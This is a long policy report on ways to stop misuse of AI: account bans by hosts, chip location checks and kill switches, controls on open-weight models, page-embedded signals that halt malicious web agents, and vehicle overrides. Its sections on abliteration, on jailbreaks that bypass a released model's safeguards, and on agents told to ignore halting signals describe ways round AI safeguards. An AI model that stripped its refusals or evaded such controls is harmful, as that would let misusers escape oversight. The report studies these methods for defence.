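On June 5, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had incorrectly suspended some users, a mistake that became public because it affected many people at once. It restored their access in 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to the copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI did not say in the notice how many people had lost access. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A staff member confirmed that an error had deactivated some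 accounts and told anyone still locked out to contact support. A host can restore everyone's access relatively easily when a single fault caused all the suspensions, but a person whom it has wrongly judged to be malicious has to win an individual appeal.

Social media offers a rough comparison. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the EU's Digital Services Act, which shows that reversals can be common when appeals are easy to make. Many of those decisions concerned single posts rather than whole accounts, so the gap between 30% and Anthropic's 10.6% does not prove that Anthropic is more accurate or less willing to admit mistakes.

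### How an outsider gets a host to act

A victim who wants a host to intervene must first find out which company hosts the model. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to establish where an incident originates, who controls the relevant switch, how to reach them and how to check that the stop worked. An ordinary victim may be unable to establish any of this. The most useful evidence to send a host is exact times, internet addresses and copies of the attacker's messages or code, which the host's investigators can compare with their logs.

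Tips from specialists can help a company find misuse of its model. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian networks. A tip from OpenAI about banned users returning to OpenAI's service led Anthropic to a covert political campaign in Kenya.

The public reporting form may be much less effective. In September 2025, researchers using the account of a fictional 13-year-old sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers. They received one reply in two weeks, which did not identify the report it answered, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and concerned content such as encouragement of self-harm, not an attack in progress, but it suggests that a victim should not rely on a general form in an emergency.

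Police usually ask a host for information about an account, not to close it, although their requests may prompt the host to investigate. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that in the second half of 2025 the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for users' content, but only one of ten emergency requests. It received 28 emergency requests in the following six months.

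In the EU, anyone can notify a host of illegal content. Regulators designate "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose notices must get priority. Member-state authorities can issue binding orders, but OpenAI received none in 2025, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. That filing covers ChatGPT and several other services, but not the programming interface that businesses and many attackers use. Unlike a notice, a court order would bind the host, but the applicant would normally have to identify the host and persuade a judge first, which is too slow for an attack that takes hours.

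### What a host cannot see or stop

Some customers have contracts that bar the host from retaining their requests and the model's answers, often because these customers handle medical, legal or commercial secrets. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but an investigator can't read the conversation later. The platform behind the chikungunya request used such a service to hide its content. After the ban, its users kept reaching Claude through partners with similar arrangements. Anthropic concluded that offering advanced biology help safely requires some data retention and evidence about who the user is. These requirements would strengthen investigations but weaken a protection that many lawful customers want.

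When customers run models on their own machines, the host may see nothing. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system could produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban ended only Claude's help with the engineering.

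Stolen credentials cause a different problem, because the attacker looks like a legitimate customer to the host. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Suspending the customer's whole account would have punished a victim of the theft. Revoking the key and issuing a new one is a narrower remedy, but it works only if the customer first removes the intruder, who could otherwise steal the new key. Customers can help by setting spending limits and watching for use they don't recognise.

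Even a perfectly targeted ban covers only one company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Hosts can respond by sharing evidence, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case. A shared blacklist would be riskier, since one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major service. It would be safer for each host to treat another's ban as a reason to investigate.

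### Whether hosts should decide

Hosts can act while an operation is still being prepared, which is the best argument for leaving the decision to them. Anthropic could see influence campaigns being planned and written, whereas social networks usually see them only once the posts are circulating. Anthropic stopped several campaigns before they had built an audience. A host can also compare activity across thousands of accounts and freeze an account in minutes. A court would need the host to provide most of the same evidence and would receive it later.

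Hosts have commercial reasons to do too little or too much about misuse. Banning a large customer costs revenue, but a misuse scandal may cost more. Hosts can also use bans to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic's 2026 threat report covers espionage, weapons development and illicit distillation, in which a rival secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic then moved to a second pool. Anthropic may well have been right about the fraud, but it investigated and decided a case in which it was the injured party.

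Hosts mostly enforce rules they wrote themselves. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions. Private rules can cover a new kind of fraud before legislators know about it. But they can also forbid lawful conduct, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that even governments may object to a supplier's terms. Hosts reply that unhappy customers can go elsewhere, but this is harder for a company that has built its product around one model than for a casual user.

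Appeals are the weakest part of the system. Under its policy, OpenAI "may reassess" a decision when a user objects, but it doesn't promise a different reviewer or a deadline. The EU gives users of some services access to out-of-court dispute settlement, but elsewhere the company that imposed the ban often makes the final decision unless the user can afford to sue.

A host's speed and inside knowledge justify letting it make the first stop, especially one that is narrow and easy to reverse. They are much weaker reasons for letting it make the final decision, because once an account is frozen, the misuse through it has ended and an independent reviewer has time to examine the evidence and hear from the user.

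## Stopping misuse through chips, data centres and networks

A customer whom the hosts have banned can still rent machines from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on them, with no host checking the requests. But the customer still needs chips, electricity and a network connection, and whoever controls any one of these could cut it off.

Feldgoise and colleagues call these places *intervention levels*. The "intervention owner" at each level is whoever has technical control of the switch, which may be a company that neither developed nor owns the AI system. Owners can often choose between a narrow stop and a broad one. On a network, they can temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections between many addresses. In a data centre, they can disconnect a single chip or the entire site. The table also lists likely owners for these examples and includes controls built into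 chips.

| Where the stop acts | Likely owner | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Internet provider, data-centre operator or victim | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Data centre | Operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole site |
| Chip firmware | Chip maker, or whoever holds the signing keys | Let one chip's licence lapse | Disable every chip of one type |

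Stopping misuse at the network or data centre needs no new technology, and a UK proposal on data-centre shutdown would rely on these methods. Blocking an address cuts off everyone who uses it, and internet providers often put many customers behind the same one. An attacker can also move to a new address within minutes. Unplugging a machine from the network ends an attack at once and is easy to undo, but the machine keeps running and could go on sorting stolen files. Cutting its power stops that too, but erases whatever the machine held only in memory, which may include evidence of the attack or a lawful tenant's unsaved results.

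### Checking what a chip is running

*Remote attestation* helps an operator find out what software is on a machine before unplugging it. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip at the factory and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, a protected component calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. A remote checker then sends a random number, and the chip returns that number and the fingerprint, signed with the secret key.

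The signature shows that the reply came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that it is not a recording of an earlier reply. The checker then compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. Even a tiny change to a program changes its fingerprint, so a tenant cannot replace an approved program without being detected.

The fingerprint identifies the program but not its purpose. If an extortionist and a hospital's security team run the same open-weight model with the same software, their fingerprints are identical. Attestation can still help an operator check that a tenant is running an agreed program, such as one that logs requests for later review. But chip makers often pair attestation with confidential computing, which encrypts a tenant's data so that even the operator cannot read it. The operator may then know which program is running but not what the tenant is doing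 with it.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Attestation can also be used to check roughly where a chip is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the random number and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply that arrives after 10 ms puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much nearer, since cables rarely run straight and signing takes time.

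Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 ms. A 10 ms reply therefore shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen, but a 40 ms reply could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Kuala Lumpur. The test can show that a chip is close to the landmark but not that it is far away, so a late or missing reply is a reason to investigate rather than proof of smuggling.

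A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put a copy on a device near the landmark.

Location verification is cheap compared with the chips it protects. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has since built its own version, which measures the delay in communicating with the company's servers. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concluded that the best approach would probably combine such measurements with a few physical inspections.

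Nvidia's software was optional at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. That changed for some customers in December 2026. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of chips so that the US Commerce Department can audit them.

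But location reveals little about misuse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. A signal-delay test checks only location. The extortionist who used Claude Code, for example, was presumably relying on chips that were where they were supposed to be.

### Expiring licences and remote disabling

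A location check only shows where a chip is. Remote disabling would let whoever controls it act on that information by sending the chip a signed command to stop or slow down. The chip's firmware would verify the signature and carry out the command. But the command has to reach the chip, so a data-centre owner who expects one can block it.

With an expiring licence, a chip works only while it has a current permit, signed by the issuer and valid for a set time or number of operations. If the issuer declines to renew the permit, the chip stops, even if its owner has disconnected it from the outside world. The chip needs a clock or counter that the owner cannot reset, since otherwise the owner could keep using an old permit indefinitely.

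Shorter licences stop misuse sooner but make chips more dependent on the issuer's servers. If the issuer discovers misuse at a random point in a 30-day licence, the misuser can continue for another 15 days on average, which is far too long to stop an extortion attack that takes hours. With a one-hour licence, the average falls to 30 minutes. But if the issuer's servers fail for more than an hour, every chip that depends on them stops, including those doing lawful work. An issuer could reduce this risk by slowing unlicensed chips before stopping them, or by giving hospitals and other critical users longer licences, though this second option would give attackers a reason to pose as hospitals.

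US congressman Bill Foster originally wanted something similar. Reuters reported that Foster, a former particle physicist who had designed computer chips, planned a bill with rules for tracking exported chips and preventing them from booting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act, which he later co-sponsored, is about tracking.

### Rules enforced by the device

Whoever issues the licences has great power over everyone who needs one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to share that power. The overview, commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, describes a security system attached to each AI chip that would automatically enforce agreed rules. The rules are "flexible" because the parties could change them after the chip left the factory.

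*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system whose main components are a "guarantee processor", which would check that the chip's work complied with the rules, and a secure enclosure to protect the hardware from tampering. In one design, called an interlock, the guarantee processor sits on the route by which data enters and leaves the chip, so it could block the data if a computation broke a rule. The paper also considers adapting the network card for this job, since it already handles the traffic between chips.

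Changing the device's rules would require approval from several parties. Suppose six governments each held a key and the device accepted a new rule only if four of them had signed it. Neither the chip maker nor any one government could then secretly add a remote off switch. But four governments are unlikely to agree on a new rule while an attack is under way, so they would have to agree in advance on a rule that somebody could invoke quickly. The device would also need some way to tell whether that rule's conditions were met.

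Rules about the size of a computation are easier to enforce through hardware than rules about its purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a mechanism that could limit how many AI chips can connect to one another. This could obstruct a secret attempt to train a very large model, but it would hardly affect an extortionist, who can run a model on a few chips.

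Attestation and location software already run on commercial chips, but the complete guarantee system is still a design, and in 2025 Petrie and colleagues were seeking funders and engineers to develop it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify compliance with some treaties, while others would need major investment in new equipment. Someone designing an override today can use attestation to find out what software a machine has loaded, but cannot yet count on a guarantee processor to stop it from running.

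### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over kill switches

Congress has focused on tracking where chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, then filed a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released defence-bill text on December 8 that would require businesses to track their chips. They expected a House vote as early as that week. They did not quote the tracking provisions, which may differ from Huizenga's wording.

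*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be a signal-delay check, a periodic inspection, or a statement from a reliable American company that all the chips are accounted for. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which might also help officials find the right data centre in an emergency. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so they would not affect a criminal renting a machine in Virginia.

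Some supporters want stricter rules. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author has no legal background, points out that "periodic" inspections, unlike random ones, give smugglers time to move evidence. Rehman also quotes the committee's March version, which required the final regulations to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. Under Huizenga's June text, the regulations "may" include that duty.

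Nvidia's main public objection is to remote disabling. In 2025, after the United States had lifted export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chips, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chips contained hidden access points (Kicevski, 2025, *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*). That August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that they did in a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

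Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. He said Nvidia's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and many other systems where a malicious shutdown could be disastrous. His example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while still letting officials read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He also compared a chip kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

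The comparison is apt, since an outside override is meant to work against the customer's wishes. Whether that is acceptable depends on who holds the control, when they may use it and how secure it is. But the security argument is strong, because a stolen key to a universal off switch could endanger every hospital that uses the chips, not just one customer as a stolen account key would.

The argument against kill switches is much weaker when applied to location checks. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, agrees with Nvidia about kill switches but argues that location checks would not expose what a chip is working on. A chip can sign a random number for a location check without having to obey a command to stop. Critics at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy object in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*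 that required location features would still give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. Any new code can contain flaws, but this risk is smaller than the risk of adding code designed to shut the chip down.

Whether the checks are practical is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the opposite. They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own location tool overseas supports his account. That decision is also hard to reconcile with the company's earlier position that such software should depend on the user's "knowledge and consent", because a cloud company that needs Nvidia's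 chips has little choice but to accept the tool.

The CAIS Action Fund overstates the bill's protection when it says the bill "prohibits" kill switches. Huizenga's text provides only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. It doesn't forbid chip makers to install one, and it preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws. IAPS has also discussed later linking location checks to remote lockdown or throttling. A foreign buyer could therefore reasonably worry that tracking chips will lead to disabling them, even if the present bill stops at tracking.

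### One misuser among many tenants

Even a perfectly secure off switch would be a poor way to stop most malicious users of hosted models. A host usually processes many people's requests on the same chips at once, because loading a large model for one person would be wasteful. Suppose a server is answering 100 users, one of whom is the extortionist. Disabling the server interrupts the other 99, and the host's software sends the extortionist's next request to another machine. Stopping the extortionist through hardware alone would require disabling every server offering the model.

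Under the decision rule described earlier, disabling one server is not worthwhile even if the misuse is certain, because it prevents almost none of the harm and causes real losses to bystanders. A hardware stop makes sense only if the host cannot or will not close the account, or is itself the misuser.

More detailed measurements of computation would not be enough to tell malicious use from legitimate use. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes certifying some chips as "High Security", with features that might include metering to detect policy breaches without revealing sensitive data. A meter might reveal that someone is training a large model, but writing a ransom demand takes nearly the same computation as writing a polite payment reminder. The two differ in their wording and in what the sender has done to the recipient.

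Stopping misuse at the hardware level works much better when the misuser has rented a whole machine. Suppose a victim gives a data-centre operator the internet address and exact times of an attack, and the operator's records show that one tenant was using that address on eight chips it shared with nobody. Disconnecting those chips stops the attack without affecting other tenants. The operator does not have to read the tenant's data, because the victim supplied the evidence of misuse. The operator should still check whether the tenant is a hired security tester, or a business whose own customers would lose service.

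Some critics of location tracking would focus on customers instead. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* recommends monitoring who acquires advanced chips and how they use them, with better customer vetting and closer monitoring of cloud services. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the pending defence bill would move in this direction by leading to a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips. Knowing who rents each machine would make it easier to stop one customer without cutting off others. However, it would not reveal what a customer with valid identification intends to do, and criminals can rent machines with stolen identities.

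### Tampering and older chips

An attacker who only rents a chip can't open it, so physical tampering is mainly a danger when the data centre's owner is malicious or working with the misuser. Such an owner could try to extract the chip's secret key, replace its firmware or interfere with its clock. If every chip has a different key, extracting one compromises only that chip. A firmware flaw is worse, because the same exploit might work on every chip. Huizenga's text sensibly calls for the Commerce Department to estimate what it would cost to defeat each protection "at-scale". A protection that costs $100,000 per chip to defeat would deter most smugglers, even though a government could still afford to defeat it on a few chips.

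AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that firmware updates could add location checks to chips already in use, and that the checks could be useful even if they aren't completely secure. But software can't add a tamper-resistant enclosure, and an owner who plans to evade the rules will not willingly install an update that enforces them.

New hardware would take years to spread. Rehman calculates that the Chip Security Act's deadlines could delay any stronger mechanisms until about four years after it becomes law. If a requirement for new chips began in 2030 and chips lasted five years, unprotected ones would still be working in 2035. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, chips from before the requirement would make up only one-eighth of the total by 2033. That gap might be tolerable in a rule meant to restrict enormous training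 projects, which need many chips, but it is much more serious when the aim is to stop a criminal, who may need only one machine and a downloaded model.

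## Stopping downloaded models and physical machines

Once someone has copied an open-weight model, its developer cannot stop it remotely, because the model runs without an account or a connection to the developer's servers. Any stop mechanism built into the model's files or the software that came with them could be removed by the user, who can alter both.

The developer also can't monitor how people use a model after release or trace an abuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the fix only reaches users who install the new version.

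Users can also stop the model from refusing. One popular technique, "abliteration", alters the parameters responsible for refusals. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Most people who download them need no special skill, since someone else has already altered the parameters.

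Size is the main remaining obstacle to running a downloaded model. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Few criminals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it, which gives a data-centre operator a chance to intervene. Operators have no such chance with models small enough to run on a laptop.

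### Partial substitutes for a switch

Withdrawing a downloadable model works only if nobody has already downloaded it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded it and reposted it elsewhere, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports.

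Model-sharing sites can remove altered models that people upload. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that many others remained. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Taking down such models makes casual misuse less convenient, but it does little against a person who can alter the original model, which is usually still available for good reasons.

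Acting against cloud hosts is more promising. Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them, and they can ban accounts just as Anthropic does. A company that only rents out machines can still disconnect a tenant whom a victim has traced. Tse and colleagues regard sharing sites and the businesses that deploy the models as the main remaining places to intervene. But there are many such businesses in many countries, and a misuser needs to find only one that doesn't check.

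A legal licence sets conditions on use. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, under restrictive terms, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such terms may influence a company that could be sued, but an extortionist will ignore them. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy.

A technical licence would encrypt the parameters and release the key only to approved users or chips. But the chip has to decrypt the parameters to use them, and a user who can read them at that point can save an unprotected copy. Preventing this requires the same kind of secure hardware that would enforce expiring chip licences. Tse and colleagues call key-based methods promising but say that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-size model. A model that ran only with the developer's permission would also lose much of what people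 value in open weights, such as the freedom to work offline and modify the model.

A developer has the most control over a model before publishing it. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the parameters of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. A delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws, but it doesn't make the released model less capable. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, but their result fits what others have found about open-weight safeguards.

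### Removing dangerous material before release

Another approach is to keep a model from acquiring dangerous abilities. This doesn't need a connection or the user's cooperation, but it isn't an override, since it applies to every user and nobody decides to stop a particular one.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, reports the company's test on real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

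*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising as training continued. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. In the test, the model received a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose.

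The company tested versions with and without the cuts, which makes the comparison unusually informative. The cuts achieved little. The released model can still do about nine-tenths of what the uncut one could, and it is far more dangerous than its predecessor. Moonshot's justification is that the model does not go beyond what closed models can already do. Constantin reports that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so a criminal who wanted the missing ability could get some of it elsewhere.

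The timing of the removal may explain part of the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

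Filtering the pretraining data seems to work better than erasing knowledge after training, at least for specialised knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. In an earlier experiment with language models, restoring the filtered knowledge took up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (fragments of words). By contrast, Tse and colleagues report that leading erasure methods have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Still, 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of a full pretraining run, so a well-funded attacker could afford it.

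Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. They filtered medical texts out of the training data and repeatedly adjusted the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting such texts. To restore the model's performance, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Their model had 1 billion parameters, compared with Kimi's 2.8 trillion.

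*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the resistance is real, arguing that the earlier language-model result came from how the model's parameters happened to be arranged. In its experiments, rearranging an unfiltered model's parameters took little compute and produced the same apparent resistance. If so, filtering may add little or no protection against someone willing to retrain the model, though it would still keep the knowledge from everyone else.

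Filtering has two other limits. First, Tse and colleagues point out that a user can give the model the missing information in a prompt or let it search for documents. Second, some dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good programming assistant, but skill at finding flaws in software comes partly from skill at writing it.

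### Stopping an agent through what it reads

Even a downloaded model has to take in outside information when it is used as an agent. If it attacks a website, it reads the site's pages, which the site's owner controls. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) test whether a defender can halt a malicious agent through what it reads. They posted their benchmark, KILLBENCH, in November 2025 and have since updated it with newer models.

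The latest version contains 550 malicious requests of eight kinds, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a website for weaknesses. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each model served as an ordinary text agent, an agent that could also see images, and an agent told in advance to ignore any signal to stop. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen 3.5 with its safeguards removed.

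The researchers placed a halting signal on the second page that each agent visited. They tested four kinds of signal: a direct command, a legal warning, a string of characters that a computer had optimised to trigger refusals, and AutoGuard, which came from an automated search for messages that lead a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate. The table shows how often malicious agents stopped as soon as they met each signal, excluding those that had already refused. It also shows what share of 250 lawful tasks a GPT-5.2 agent completed. Without a signal, it completed 78.7%.

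| Signal | Malicious agents halted, average | Lawful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

AutoGuard's success rate varied widely between agents. It halted 98% of malicious requests on the image-reading Grok agent, but averaged only 16.4% on agents instructed to ignore signals like AutoGuard's. A malicious controller can add such an instruction in a minute. AutoGuard still halted a Qwen model with its safeguards removed 39.5% of the time, while the legal warning stopped almost none of that model's requests.

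The harm to lawful agents is an even bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 GPT-5.2 agents visit a page that carries the AutoGuard signal, and 10 of them are malicious. The signal would halt about 5 of the malicious agents and prevent about 560 lawful ones from finishing their tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest putting signals only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would protect most lawful visitors but leave the rest of the site undefended.

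Real attackers' agents would probably be harder to stop than the benchmark's. Lee and colleagues ensured that every agent saw the signal, but an attacker could filter it out before the model read the page, or restart an agent that had stopped. They also tested only web agents, ran each combination once, and measured whether an agent halted, not whether it had caused harm. A site owner can reasonably use such signals as one low-effort layer of defence, but should still block the attacker's connection and limit what any visitor can download. Breaking into the attacker's computer to stop the agent could expose the site owner to liability.

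### Cars, drones and aircraft

Engineers have longer experience of overriding vehicles, where the person in control may be a thief or a hijacker. Their designs had to account for the possibility that the vehicle could be out of contact or that stopping it could hurt someone, problems that rarely arise when a host closes an account.

| Override | Trigger | What it relies on | If that fails | Danger to people nearby |
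|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing a stolen car | A theft report, and police who can see the car | Mobile network and satellite positioning | The car keeps going | A collision from behind |
| Drone geofence | The drone reaches a mapped zone | Satellite positioning and a stored map | The drone may enter the zone | Small at the boundary; greater in a forced landing |
| Taking over a drone | A credible threat to a protected place | The drone's radio link | The drone follows its programmed route or response | The drone may come down on a crowd |
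| Taking over an airliner (proposed) | A cockpit break-in or a signal from the ground | A radio link at first, then the autopilot | The hijacker may keep control | A crash, unless the aircraft can reach a runway |

General Motors has offered *remote slowdown* through its OnStar service since the 2009 model year. After the owner reports a theft, OnStar locates the car, and police confirm that they can see it and that conditions are safe. OnStar then gradually reduces engine power by sending a command over the mobile network. The steering and brakes continue to work. The command doesn't reach the car if it is in a tunnel or the thief has disabled the antenna.

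Slowing the car gradually gives the drivers behind it time to respond. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second. If it suddenly brakes hard, a driver following one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit it, even if both cars brake equally well. If it instead slows by 1 metre per second every second, it takes half a minute to stop. OnStar can also block the ignition, which is safer still because it acts only when someone tries to start a parked car.

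A *geofence* stops a drone from entering certain areas, such as the airspace around an airport. The drone compares its satellite position with a stored map, so it needs no contact with the manufacturer and nobody has to decide to stop it. It usually can't take off inside a restricted zone, and it hovers if it reaches the edge of one. Blocking the satellite signal or installing modified software can defeat the geofence.

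DJI, the largest drone maker, introduced geofencing in 2013 although American law did not require it. In January 2025 the company replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss. It argued that operators should be responsible for their own flights, and that the old system had delayed legitimate work, including some by emergency services. It also pointed out that drones now broadcast an identification signal that helps the authorities find the pilot. Identification may deter a careless hobbyist, but it does not keep a determined attacker's drone out of an airport. The change also shows that a manufacturer can withdraw a voluntary override at any time.

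In a *counter-drone takeover*, equipment on the ground detects the drone's radio link, imitates the pilot's controller and guides the drone to a safe landing place. Since 2018, US law has allowed certain federal agencies to seize control of drones that threaten protected sites or events. Jamming is a cruder method that only cuts the link. The drone then does whatever its settings specify, such as hovering, landing or returning to its starting point, and an attacker can choose those settings.

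Defenders cannot take over a drone by radio if it has no radio link. A drone can follow a programmed route without a pilot, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Defenders then have to use nets, interceptors or gunfire, any of which can bring the drone down on the people they are trying to protect.

An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so proposals for dealing with hijackings redirect the aircraft. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Boeing designed an autopilot that no one on board could switch off, and patented it in 2006. The pilots, a sensor detecting force on the cockpit door, or a signal from the ground could activate the autopilot, which would then fly the aircraft to an airport and land. If the radio link failed after activation, it could follow a route stored on board. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University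 of California, Berkeley, proposed a system without ground control, called "soft walls," that would use a stored map to steer an aircraft away from forbidden airspace, much like a drone's geofence.

No airliner is known to carry either system. Interest revived in 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The head of Germany's air traffic control service suggested developing a way to take over such a flight from the ground. Critics usually object that pilots may need to override a faulty computer, and that a ground link would give hijackers a way to seize an aircraft without boarding it. Attackers have already hacked systems for disabling cars, and a similar attack on aircraft could be far worse.

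### Robots and vehicles run by AI

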